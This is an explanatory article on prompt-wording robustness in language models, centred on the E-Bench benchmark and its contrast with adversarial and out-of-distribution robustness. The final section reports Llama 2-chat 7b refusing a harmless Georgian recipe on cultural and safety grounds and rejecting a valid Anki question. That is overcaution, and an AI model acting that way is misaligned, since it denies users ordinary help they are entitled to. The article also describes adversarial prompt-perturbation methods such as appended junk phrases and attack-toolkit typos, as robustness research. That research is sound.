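# Ease of use as a form of robustness in large language models, compared with adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness

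## What it means for a language model to be easy to use

People use a large language model, a program that replies to text with text, by typing requests in ordinary language. Some write full sentences, some write a few words, some write as they talk, and nearly everyone makes typing errors. *E-Bench* (2024), a paper by researchers at Baidu and Peking University, defines ease of use as how well a model maintains the quality of its answers when ordinary users word the same request differently. A first version came out in June 2024, and COLING, a conference on computational linguistics, published the paper in January 2025.

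The conference version of *E-Bench* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small programming task. The user wants a line of Python, `print("Hello World!")`, translated into Ruby. Only the instruction in front of the code changes between versions of the prompt.

| Kind of wording | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Original | You are given a Python command and are required to convert it into Ruby. |
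| Paraphrase | Your task is to translate a given Python command into Ruby. |
| Short version | Convert a Python command into Ruby. |
| Spoken version | Next, I will provide a Python command. Could you help me convert it to Ruby. |
| Typing errors (in the original) | You are given a python commad and are required to convert it into Ruuby. |

A programmer would answer all five with the same line, `puts "Hello World!"`, and a user expects the model to do the same. The answers need not match word for word, and some may include an explanation that others lack. But if the model gave a correct line for the first wording and a wrong one for the fourth, a user who wrote the fourth would be baffled, because the two wordings mean the same thing.

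### Some terms

A prompt is the text a person sends to a model. Software splits it into tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words, and the model works from those. This is one reason why a change that a human reader would hardly notice can matter. Zhang and colleagues describe a case with a small chat model, Llama 2-chat 7b. A request about cookies used the word "make", which the spoken version replaced with "whipping". The software split "whipping" into two tokens, the second of which was "ipping". The model uses numerical weights, called "attention", to link each token to others. After the rewording, the link between "cookies" and the first half of "whipping" disappeared, and the weight fell on the meaningless second half. The researchers looked for such patterns in examples where the answer had become much worse, so the case illustrates a possible mechanism but does not establish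 that the lost link caused the bad answer.

Measuring such effects requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The benchmark's own wording of a task is the original prompt, and reworded versions count as better or worse relative to it. A perturbation is a controlled change that a researcher makes to the prompt to test the model. It is meaning-preserving if the changed prompt still calls for the same answer, as every rewording in the table does.

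Many everyday requests, such as for a recipe or a short description of a film, have no single right answer. For these, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In E-Bench the judge is GPT-4, which compares each answer with a reference answer from an older model. A model's score is the share of its answers that GPT-4 judges better than the reference.

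### The argument behind the proposal

Zhang and colleagues start from the complaint that people who use language models have to write a prompt, look at the output, rewrite the prompt and try again. Users have no theory to predict which wording will work best on a given task, and what they learn on one model may not carry over to the next. The search for good wordings has become a craft called prompt engineering.

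The researchers argue that a person can understand two people who phrase the same thing differently, and that a model convenient for human use should manage this too, even when the message has typing errors. They are concerned with what may be called user-side variation, which means differences in prompts that come from users' habits, skill or slips, without any intent to make the model fail. They therefore distinguish ease of use from adversarial robustness (how well a model performs on inputs chosen to make it fail) and from out-of-distribution robustness (how well it performs on inputs of a different kind from its training or reference data).

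The researchers assume the comparison with people rather than testing it. They cite earlier work on dialogue systems in support, and they checked by hand that their rewordings stayed understandable, but they did not test whether people answer the reworded requests as well as the originals. Hardly anybody would dispute the assumption for a request as plain as the Ruby one. It is weaker for a request with few details, where a helpful person might well ask for clarification.

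From the premise they get a measure, the performance drop:

performance drop = score on original prompts − score on reworded prompts

By this definition, a model is easier to use the closer its scores on the original and reworded prompts are. Suppose one model wins 40 comparisons in 100 whatever the wording, and another wins 95 on the original prompts and 90 on the reworded ones. The first model counts as easier to use because its score doesn't drop, while the second model's drops by five points, even though every group of users would get better answers from the second. The measure is meant to separate stability from ability, but the drop is of little use to someone choosing a model unless the scores are reported with it.

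The researchers' description of ease of use is also slightly ambiguous. They write in one place that it is higher when the two scores are closer, and in another that it is better when the drop is smaller. These statements agree when rewording lowers the score. But when a model scores higher on the reworded prompts, the drop is negative, so a larger gain counts as better under the second statement and worse under the first. Closeness is the more sensible measure for a property that is supposed to be about stability, since the benchmark's own wording is not necessarily the best or most natural way to ask.

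### Other names for much the same thing

Researchers write about this behaviour under several labels, and each puts the weight somewhere else.

Prompt sensitivity is the broadest of these terms. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) define it as a substantial change in a model's behaviour when the wording, ordering or formatting of the prompt changes but the task stays equivalent. The definition covers changes for better or worse, and it includes details that ordinary users seldom think about, such as the order of worked examples in a prompt. They pair it with specification fragility, which means that a model may break down when the user knows what they want but the prompt fails to convey it, because the request leaves something unsaid or slightly ambiguous. The Ruby rewordings are cases of prompt sensitivity because each contains the whole request, while a two-word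 message from somebody in a hurry may be a case of either.

The same review lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that have persisted from GPT-3 to the GPT-5 family. According to the review, the models' sensitivity has shifted from carefully built examples towards phrasing, the requested output format, the structure of the conversation and the available tools. The review draws on published documents and earlier studies and includes no new experiment on wording, so it is better evidence of how researchers use the term than of how sensitive the newer models are.

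A model is brittle if its correct answers become wrong when only the wording of the question changes. A model that gives the same correct answer in a chattier tone when the question is chattier is sensitive in a loose sense, but not brittle.

The label non-adversarial robustness puts the stress on chance. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, treat the change to a prompt as random. Write *x* for an input in numerical form, *δx* for a random disturbance and *M(x)* for a value that some part of the model computes from the input. What interests them is the average, over many disturbances, of

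*M(x + δx) − M(x)*

If the disturbances average to zero, they scatter the model's internal values around the original value. Otherwise, they push the values in a particular direction, which the researchers call a perturbation-induced bias. They argue that this bias is a major cause of lost robustness and that a correction inside the model can sometimes offset it. Their work is relevant to ease of use because it starts from random changes rather than the most damaging change an opponent could find.

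Their experiments test different kinds of changes from the Ruby example. They include keyboard typos, but also invisible characters, markup around the text and changes to the layout of the prompt template, few of which a person would produce by accident. They include no paraphrases or spoken phrasing. On some tasks the random changes improved the results, which would count as sensitivity even though no user would complain about it. For their main tests, the researchers kept only tasks on which the changes reduced a model's performance by more than 1%. That selection suits a study of remedies, but it cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

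### The older meaning of ease of use

"Ease of use" was a technical term long before language models. Fred Davis's article "Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology" appeared in Management Information Systems Quarterly in 1989. According to Newcastle University's TheoryHub entry *perceived ease of use*, Davis defined the term as the degree to which a person believes that using a system "would be free of effort". He measured it with six questionnaire items. The concept became half of a well-known theory. According to *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023), in this theory people's intention to use a technology predicts whether they accept it, and that intention depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is.

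Davis's term refers to a user's belief, while the performance drop is a property of a model's answers, so the two may not match. Someone who always words requests in the same way may find a model easy to use and never learn that other wordings work badly. A user who has heard that good results take clever prompts may expect a model to be hard to use even when its answers hardly vary with wording.

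The international standard on the subject uses the wider word "usability". ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines it as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a system, in a specified context of use, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Each of these words has its own definition:

- Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals.
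- Efficiency is the resources used in relation to the results, typically time, human effort, costs and materials.
- Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet his or her needs and expectations.
- The context of use is the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources and environment.

ISO adds two notes that are directly relevant to E-Bench: usability means more than people commonly understand by "ease-of-use", and it is an outcome of use rather than an attribute of a product, although a product's attributes can contribute to it. Stability across wordings is such an attribute. Researchers can measure it without involving users, and it may help those who use the model.

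The standard is also useful for thinking about typing errors. It uses the term "use error" instead of "user error" to avoid implying that the user is at fault, and it notes that such errors can come from a mismatch between the user and the interface, the task or the environment. Zhang and colleagues go further by counting a worse answer to "Ruuby" against the model, which makes tolerating the typo part of the model's job.

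### What stability across wordings leaves out

Suppose a model returns the correct line of Ruby for all five instructions. In ISO's terms, this is some evidence of effectiveness, because the result is accurate whichever of the five the user writes. It would probably improve efficiency too, because a user whose first wording works doesn't need to try another. But that benefit is an inference, because the performance drop doesn't measure time or effort. It also doesn't measure whether users could tell that the answer was right, how long newcomers took to learn what the model is good for, or whether users were satisfied.

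Stability across wordings leaves out parts of ease of use, and the largest is probably knowing what to ask. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, lists three typical difficulties. Users find the models powerful but hard to steer towards exactly what they need. They are unsure how long and detailed a prompt should be and what information it must contain. They also feel that they are starting afresh with every new prompt, and they rely mostly on trial and error. A model that was perfectly stable across wordings would remove some of the trial and error, but much of the other difficulty would remain.

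In the survey's example, a user who asks for the best time of year to visit Paris may get a hasty, general answer. If the user adds that they love the off-season and asks the model to reply as a travel guide would, the answer is likely to be closer to what they need. The longer prompt adds a preference, so it is not just a rewording of the shorter one. A model could give equally general advice for every paraphrase, abbreviation and misspelling of the short question, with a performance drop of zero, and this user would still not get suitable advice if they didn't know the preference was worth mentioning.

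A person given a sparse request would often ask for the missing details. *E-Bench* covers only single-turn conversations, with one prompt and one answer, and lists this as a limitation. A model that responds to a sparse request with a sensible question may therefore be judged worse than a reference answer that guessed, even if the user would have been glad to reply and better served by doing so.

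## How ease of use differs from adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness

The same misspelled prompt can appear in tests of ease of use, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution robustness. The tests differ in how the misspelling got into the prompt and how the researcher uses the score.

Let *i* be a request, meaning what a user wants, and let *x* be one way somebody might word it. Let *q(x, i)* be the quality of the model's answer to *x*, judged by how well it serves *i*. Quality can be a grade or a success rate.

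Ease of use needs one more quantity, *p(x | i)*, which is the share of users with request *i* who choose wording *x*. The average quality for that request is

average = sum over all wordings *x* of *p(x | i)* × *q(x, i)*

The average can hide that a model handles some wordings well and others badly, so the spread of *q* matters too. A common measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

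An attacker doesn't care how many users choose a wording. Adversarial robustness therefore concerns

minimum = lowest *q(x, i)* for any wording *x* in *C(i)*

where *C(i)* is the set of wordings that the attacker may use. The researcher has to limit this set, for instance to prompts that differ from the original by a few letters or that keep its meaning. Otherwise the minimum would be meaningless, because the attacker could replace the request with gibberish.

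Out-of-distribution robustness compares two populations of inputs. Suppose that pairs of requests and wordings follow a distribution *P* in the training or reference data and another distribution *P′* in use. The quantity of interest is

average of *q* under *P* − average of *q* under *P′*

In out-of-distribution settings, what people ask may change as well as how they word it. For example, people may start asking legal questions of a model that its developers tested on film reviews.

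| | Ease of use | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what picks the wording | Ordinary users, by habit, skill or slip | A person or program looking for a failure | A change in the users, the subject or the setting |
| What stays fixed | The request | The request and the limits on permitted changes | Often only the general task |
| Which statistic matters | Average and spread over the wordings people use | Lowest quality over the permitted wordings | Average quality on the new inputs, compared with the old |
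| What counts as failure | Users get worse answers because of how they write | One permitted wording makes the model fail | Quality falls on unfamiliar inputs |
| What remedy follows | Make answers steadier under everyday variation, or ask for missing details | Train on the hardest cases and defend the system | Add data from the new setting, or recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline |

A model receives only text, so it usually cannot distinguish a typo such as "Ruuby" from a deliberate test. The writer's intent matters because it determines which wordings the model will receive and how often.

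### Two models and ten wordings

Suppose that users can put a request in ten ways. Model A answers correctly 90% of the time on nine of the wordings and 20% of the time on the tenth. Model B answers correctly 80% of the time on all ten. If users choose each wording equally often, model A averages

(9 × 90% + 20%) / 10 = 83%

and model B averages 80%. On the worst wording, model B wins by 80% to 20%.

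Now suppose that 40% of users choose the tenth wording, perhaps because it is the clipped style that people use on a phone. Model A's average becomes

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

while model B's stays at 80%. Neither model has changed. If *s* is the share of users who choose the tenth wording, model A averages 90 − 70*s*, which equals 80 when *s* is one seventh, or about 14%.

| Share choosing the tenth wording | Model A, average | Model A, standard deviation | Model B, average |
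|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 21 points | 80% |
| 14% | 80% | 24 points | 80% |
| 40% | 62% | 34 points | 80% |

Model B has no spread at all, so it is steadier whatever users do. At a share of 10%, model A has the better average but model B has the smaller spread, and the definition of ease of use doesn't specify how much average performance to give up for a smaller spread. Who bears the failures is relevant to that choice. If people keep to their habits, nobody experiences model A's 83% average, because nine users in ten get 90% and the tenth gets 20% every time.

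A worst-phrasing score, which uses the tested wording that a model handles worst for each request, would put model B first in every row. The average can't rank the models until we know how often people use each style of wording, which most benchmarks don't measure. *E-Bench*, for example, contains 200 paraphrases, 200 short versions and 200 spoken versions, but these equal numbers are a design choice and don't show how common each style is among users.

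### Why the remedies differ

Adversarial training follows directly from the minimum. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) describes it as training the model on examples constructed to maximise the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Consistency training compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs for a clean prompt and a perturbed version of it, and penalises the difference. Developers can combine the two methods by searching for the perturbed prompt that changes the output most.

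Consistency training suits ease of use better, provided that the perturbed prompts resemble what users write. But a consistency penalty doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so a model can satisfy it by repeating the same mistake. A small average difference between answers can also hide a change in an important part. For example, a recipe could come back nearly word for word with only the oven temperature changed. The same paper raises a similar concern, that most methods treat an answer as a whole although some segments may be much less stable than others.

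The repair that Zhou and colleagues propose for random changes is cheaper. It subtracts a correction *b* from one of the model's internal values *M(x)*, to offset the average push:

*M\*(x) = M(x) − b*

A model might answer "yes" when a value is above zero and "no" otherwise. If typing errors tend to lower the value, some answers that should be "yes" become "no". Subtracting a negative *b* raises the value again. Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't need the correct answers to the task. It also avoids retraining the whole model.

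This method corrects for the average shift but not for the variation around it. This helps somewhat when the disturbances are random, but an attacker can still look for a change that shifts the value the other way. The correction can fail even with random changes, as Zhou and colleagues found in their experiments. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks in which the first token decided the answer. Whether the correction works on long answers from much larger models is still an open question.

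Training a model on more varied prompts may not be enough either. In a study of 52 tasks summarised by Zhou and colleagues, Seleznyov and colleagues (2025) found that a light form of retraining did not consistently improve robustness, even when the training data included varied prompts.

The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes, as part of robustness to unfamiliar inputs, the ability to recognise them and to refuse to answer what the model doesn't know. Refusing may be the best response to a legal question outside the model's competence, but refusing a misspelled request to turn Python into Ruby would be a failure of ease of use.

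### Where the boundaries blur

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a well-known benchmark, uses attack methods for the purpose of an ease-of-use test, which is to simulate the prompts that real users might write. Its 4,788 prompts contain typos and synonyms, as well as English translated from Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean to imitate people from different countries. Zhu and colleagues call all of these prompts adversarial, but admit that applying the word to ordinary slips is "a slight abuse of terminology". Other researchers often cite the benchmark as PromptBench, which is also the name of a software library that includes its attacks. The paper on the library, *PromptBench* (2023), states the same aim of resembling common user errors.

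The formula behind the benchmark belongs to an attacker. A prompt *P* gives the instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive", and the model applies it to many examples. The search looks for a permitted change *δ* that makes the model's total error as large as possible:

maximise, over all *δ* in *C*, the sum of the losses on the examples when the instruction is *P + δ*

Generating one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Ordinary users don't try that many versions of a prompt and keep the one that works worst.

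In a check with human readers, at least 85% agreed that the prompts were acceptable. This supports including them in the allowed set *C*, but it leaves *p(x | i)* unknown, because people can accept a sentence that hardly anyone would write. Some of the changes look unlikely to occur as user errors. One method appends "and true is true" to the prompt (five times in one variant), and another appends a random string of ten letters and digits.

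Zhu and colleagues' results are hard to interpret as a measure of everyday use. Word substitutions caused the largest average drops, 31% and 33% for the two methods in the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 39%. The two methods for making typos caused drops of 17% and 21%, and translated prompts caused a drop of 22%. The researchers started from the three best-performing prompts of each type, so some decline would probably have appeared with any rewording.

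The choice of wordings can affect a comparison between models. Searching for bad prompts against GPT-4 was too expensive, so the researchers tested it on prompts that the search had found for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's scores fell by 18% on average and GPT-4's by 8%. Because the prompts were selected for ChatGPT's weaknesses, the gap may reflect that selection as well as any difference in robustness. E-Bench has a milder form of this problem, since it uses attack software to generate its typing errors.

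User-side variation also overlaps with distribution shift. If a dialect is rare in a model's training text, everyday wording in that dialect is an unfamiliar input for the model. The same may be true of typing errors. E-Bench similarly suggests that the Vicuna models handled spoken wording comparatively well because their developers had trained them on conversations that users had shared. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of a few models that also differ in other ways.

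Still, neither property implies the other. A model might have seen thousands of misspellings in training and still answer misspelled requests badly. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define the average effect of a random change without reference to the training data, whereas a distribution shift always involves comparing two sets of data. In the example with ten wordings, the rise from 10% to 40% is a distribution shift if the researchers tested the wordings in equal shares. A model can therefore seem easy to use in the laboratory but prove harder to use for a different group of people.

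Ease of use is harder to distinguish from adversarial robustness when a model handles many requests, because rare wordings that cause failures then appear regularly without an attacker. Suppose that one user in 10,000 chooses a wording that lowers the success rate from 90% to 20%. The average success rate drops by only 0.007 percentage points, but a service that handles ten million such requests a day will receive the bad wording about a thousand times a day.

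A bound that Zhou and colleagues derive for their internal values has the same feature. Take *m* inputs and disturb each of them at random. Let *B* be the largest average shift for any input and *V* an upper limit on the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − *φ*, all *m* values stay within

*B* + √(*V* × *m* / *φ*)

of their original positions. The more inputs the guarantee has to cover, the weaker it becomes. The bound concerns numbers inside the model and not the quality of answers, but the reason carries over: among many random disturbances, a few will be unusually bad.

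How much weight rare wordings deserve depends on the harm they could cause. Average quality is probably a good enough measure when a rare wording leads to a dull film summary, but if it could lead to a wrong dose of medicine, the service's operator would want to know about the worst wordings even when few people use them. A low percentile of quality, such as the level that 99.9% of uses exceed, would be a sensible compromise between the average and the minimum, though it still requires an estimate of how people word their requests.

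### How researchers sort the kinds of robustness

Because these categories overlap so much, researchers define them differently. In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues recognise adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness and treat evaluation as a separate topic. They define adversarial robustness as handling intentionally manipulated prompts, yet they also include spelling errors, grammatical errors and ambiguity under it, as "general noise".

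Their overall definition of robustness is closer to ease of use, since it requires accurate and relevant responses however users phrase their questions. The formula that follows, however, is about the worst case. The model's parameters are chosen to minimise the error under the largest permitted disturbance, plus a penalty for the distance between the results on clean and disturbed inputs.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe the usage in machine learning as a split between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness, where the non-adversarial side covers both distribution shifts and noise. This split groups typing errors with distribution shifts, such as a new X-ray machine that changes how the images look, whereas Zhang and colleagues would group them with attacks.

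A third way to classify robustness is by the part of the system being tested. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier survey, distinguishes prompt, task and alignment robustness. Its section on prompts covers both the PromptBench attacks and a test of typos, because the survey does not group changes by intent.

The terms can conflict even within a single benchmark. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on health questions in 15 languages. It distinguishes robustness from adversarial attacks and ties it to typical situations that users meet, such as noisy inputs and informal language. Yet one of its robustness tests, which includes misspelled medical terms, is called "Adversarial Noise". Colloquial language has a separate test.

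Some work from 2026 separates ordinary variation from attacks more sharply. Zhou and colleagues study only non-adversarial robustness. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), is mainly about attacks, but it measures how far outputs shift under small changes separately from how likely bad outputs are under the worst permitted change. Other work, such as *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, places typing errors and paraphrases on a continuum with deliberate attacks.

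It makes sense to describe prompts as a range from ordinary to adversarial, since an attacker can use a typo and a user can type a damaging phrase by accident. The range is less helpful for choosing a statistic, because whoever computes a score must either weight the wordings by how often people use them or take the lowest result.

### Whether the term adds anything

A sceptic could still object that ease of use is only average-case prompt sensitivity under another name, and the literature gives this objection some support. *PromptResponse* (2026), a paper on prompts for programming tasks, lists E-Bench under "prompt stability" with two other projects, which it describes without using the term "ease of use". The Prompt Stability Score measures how consistently a model labels texts across similar instructions. PromptSET is a collection of reworded quiz questions for predicting which versions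 a model will answer correctly. Even the researchers who proposed ease of use call it "somewhat similar" to traditional robustness.

Models A and B show that high average performance and stability don't always occur together. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. If the same were always true of models, users could largely infer one quantity from the other, and the separate term might be redundant. But the finding compares prompts and doesn't establish the same relation between models. It may also partly reflect arithmetic, because scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

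Ease of use differs from average-case prompt sensitivity in what it averages over. Prompt sensitivity can be averaged over random typos, layouts, the order of examples in the prompt or any other variation a researcher finds convenient. Ease of use is averaged over the wordings that ordinary users choose, weighted by how often they choose them. It also measures the quality of the answers, whereas a model can get a high consistency score by being wrong in the same way each time. In the worked example, the difference between the two measures is enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

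This reply defends the concept better than it defends existing measurements. A test that gives equal weight to machine-made paraphrases lacks the information about users that is supposed to distinguish ease of use from other kinds of robustness, so the sceptic's description is fair for such a test.

### When two prompts make the same request

All these comparisons assume that the researcher can tell when two wordings express the same request. This is easy for "Convert a Python command into Ruby" and its longer paraphrase, but harder when a request is shortened. The short versions in E-Bench have on average over 30% fewer words than the originals. Some of the missing words will have been padding, but others may have stated a condition that the answer had to meet. When the researchers reviewed the cases in which rewording had spoiled an answer from Llama 2-chat 7b, they found some in which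 the model had treated the request as incomplete and asked for more information.

The notation *q(x, i)* has two arguments for this reason. Suppose two people both type "how do I cook rice", but one has a rice cooker and the other has a saucepan. The wording *x* is identical but the requests differ, so an answer about the saucepan scores well for one user and badly for the other. No model or person could give a single short answer that is ideal for both. A model could cover both cases, which makes the answer longer, or ask a question, which takes more time.

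Performance can therefore drop after a prompt is shortened either because the model misread a prompt that was still sufficient or because the prompt no longer contained enough information. Researchers could tell which by giving the short prompts to people who know the subject. If the people answer as well as they did with the full prompts and the model doesn't, the model caused the drop. If both do worse, the prompt lost necessary information, and the change should not have been called meaning-preserving.

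Tone is a different problem because it can rightly affect an answer. A child who asks in simple words why the sky is blue needs a simpler explanation than a physics student who asks about the scattering of light. Someone in obvious distress about an illness may need a gentler reply than someone who asks about it with detachment. In both cases the vocabulary, length or manner changes, but the facts should stay correct. Someone who measured only how similar the answers were would count this adaptation as instability.

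A test by Ghosh and colleagues illustrates this in a medical setting. They add a risk factor, such as a family history of a disease, to a patient's description and then explicitly negate its influence in the question. The model should answer as though nobody had mentioned the factor. They score how similar its answers are with and without the factor.

This is a reasonable test of whether the model attends to the negation, but a model that ignored family history altogether could also do very well on it. A companion test would keep the risk factor and check that the advice changes where it should. Tests of everyday wording could be paired in the same way, with some changes that should leave the substance of the answer alone and others that should alter it. Stability is worth having only under changes that don't affect what the user needs, since a program that returned the same paragraph to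 every prompt would be perfectly stable but useless.

### The distinction in European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for accidents and attacks involving high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. In the version of the European Commission's *Article 15* page from before the Act's amendment in July 2026, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The threats it lists include inputs designed to make a model err.

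The practical measures differ accordingly. In paragraph 4, the article mentions technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. In paragraph 5, it mentions measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks.

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as a rule about unintentional causes and match it with non-adversarial robustness in machine learning. They match paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, with adversarial robustness. The European ethics guidelines of 2019 treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, but the Commission separated the two in its first draft of the AI Act. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act also covers unintentional causes, which Nolte and colleagues consider a source of ambiguity.

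A typing error fits paragraph 4 fairly well. A correct sentence in dialect, or a polite but roundabout request, is harder to fit because the user has made no error. One could argue that the system itself is inconsistent if it gives such a user worse answers. However, the article doesn't mention wording or set a limit on how far performance may drop. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness.

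Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research on robustness tests models. This could matter a good deal for ease of use, because a company might meet a requirement by adding a spelling corrector or a form that asks for missing details, even if the underlying language model remained as sensitive as before. A good score for the model would also not establish that the finished system works well for its users.

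None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and according to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. The new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 15 in section 2.

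## The benchmark that introduced the term

*E-Bench* introduced the term "ease of use" and is, its creators believe, the first test of it. It compares the scores of six models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a 2023 benchmark for how well chat models follow instructions, before and after changes to the wording. The prompts come from five older collections and range from recipe requests to small programming tasks.

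### How the researchers built it

The researchers chose 205 prompts at random and added typing errors to them. They sorted the other 600 by the number of words in the instruction, then wrote short versions of the 200 longest (which they call "summarization"), spoken versions of the 200 shortest ("colloquialism"), and paraphrases of the 200 in between ("paraphrasing"). The first version of *E-Bench* used the term "simplification" instead of "summarization".

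| Change | Prompts | Shortest and longest original instruction | Average words before | Average words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 200 | 10 to 20 words | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Short version | 200 | 20 to 151 words | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Spoken version | 200 | 1 to 10 words | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Typing errors | 205 | 1 to 142 words | 20.3 | 20.4 |

As in the Ruby example, the researchers changed only the instruction, not any material it applied to, such as a line of code or a film title.

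GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of the rewordings. For paraphrases, the researchers told it to keep the meaning, use different vocabulary and let the length vary randomly around the original length. Short versions had to reuse as many of the original words as possible. For spoken versions, they asked for contractions, regional idioms and relaxed sentences, and warned against overusing openers such as "Hey". They then read every result and rewrote the poorest by hand. They don't report how many they replaced.

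The typing errors came from OpenAttack, a toolkit of methods for attacking models that process text. The researchers used three of these methods, TextBugger, PWWS and one based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), making about one change per ten words. They also reviewed these results by hand. They then ran the same methods on the 600 reworded prompts to test requests that were both reworded and mistyped.

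The reference answers for GPT-4's comparisons came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A model's score against these answers is its win rate.

### Results for the models of 2023

The six models date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, although *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) still measured drops in newer models. In the table, "7b" and "13b" mean 7 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

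| Model | Paraphrase | Short version | Spoken version | Average of the three | Typing errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7b | 9.00 | 6.69 | 16.00 | 10.56 | 13.78 |
| Llama 2-chat 13b | 3.00 | 2.01 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 14.87 |
| Vicuna 7b | 7.50 | 6.12 | 1.14 | 4.92 | 13.65 |
| Vicuna 13b | 6.00 | −1.50 | 2.60 | 2.37 | 12.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.93 | 7.71 | 6.50 | 5.38 | 10.80 |
| GPT-4 | 1.23 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 5.31 |

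All figures are drops in percentage points, so the negative number means Vicuna 13b did slightly better on the short versions than on the originals.

Vicuna 13b and GPT-4 had the same average drop in performance across the three rewordings, although GPT-4 won 91.50% of its comparisons on reworded prompts and Vicuna 13b won 78.47%. In the two model families tested at two sizes, the larger model's performance dropped about half as much as the smaller one's. The researchers conclude that larger models tend to be more stable when the wording changes. Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend, and the larger Vicuna's performance dropped slightly more than the smaller one's on spoken wording.

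The researchers also infer that reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for answers people prefer, may not be necessary for ease of use. Llama 2-chat went through this stage, while Vicuna, which starts from Llama 2, did not, and Vicuna held up better. The scores support this cautious inference, but they don't show that reinforcement learning makes a model harder to use, because the Vicuna models also learned from different conversations.

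The strangest result concerns rewording and typing errors together. Typing errors alone took GPT-4 from 93.96% to 88.65%. Added to reworded prompts, they did far more damage:

| GPT-4's win rate | Original | Reworded | Reworded, with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 95.48% | 94.25% | 58.00% |
| Short version | 94.00% | 90.50% | 63.50% |
| Spoken version | 92.25% | 89.75% | 68.00% |

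Paraphrasing and typing errors together lowered GPT-4's win rate by 37.5 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects, about 6.5 points (1.23 + 5.31). Across all six models, adding typing errors to reworded prompts lowered the win rate by 22 to 39 points, compared with 5 to 15 points for typing errors alone. The researchers do not explain why the combined effect is so much larger.

GPT-4 did not consistently lose more on shorter instructions, even though a single damaged word is a larger part of a short request. It lost 27 points on the short versions, which average 19.3 words, but only 5.31 on the set with typing errors alone, which averages 20.3. It lost least on the spoken versions, which have the fewest words.

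The researchers never added typing errors to the original wording of the 600 prompts, which could have been a helpful comparison. The score for typing errors alone comes from a different set of 205 prompts. Models may cope badly when a reworded request also contains typos, or the attack software may have done more damage in the combined set. The scores can't be used to separate these two explanations.

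The jump also inflates the paper's summary figure. Across the six models, the "overall" drop for typing errors is 25.15 points, but this average includes the combined condition. The drop for typing errors alone is 11.87 points, less than half as large.

*PromptResponse*, from August 2026, cites the benchmark as showing that larger models do better when the wording changes but struggle with typos. That slightly overstates the larger models' trouble with typos, since GPT-4 had the smallest drop of all with typing errors alone. The benchmark's researchers reported no clear trend with model size.

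### Why Llama 2-chat 7b did badly

To find out why the weakest model lost so many points, the researchers read the cases where its answer beat the reference on the original prompt but lost on the reworded one. Most often, the model had disputed the premise of the request. Its second most common response was to refuse on safety or ethical grounds, and in other cases it asked for more information. The researchers found no such pattern in GPT-4.

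In one case, a user of the flashcard program Anki asked, "When I open Anki browser, It shuts down. how can i fix this?" The model's suggestions included checking for updates. The paraphrase read, "My Anki browser closes each time I launch it; what's the solution?" This time the model called the question confusing and objected that Anki has no browser component, even though the original question had also mentioned the Anki browser.

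The safety example concerns kubdari, a Georgian dish. In the original prompt, the user explained that they liked to host guests, were collecting recipes and wanted to try some Georgian dishes, then asked for a recipe, and the model supplied one. When the prompt was shortened to "Can you provide a Kubdari recipe?", the model declined on the grounds that the dish is associated with a specific culture, and added that it avoids harmful, unethical or illegal information.

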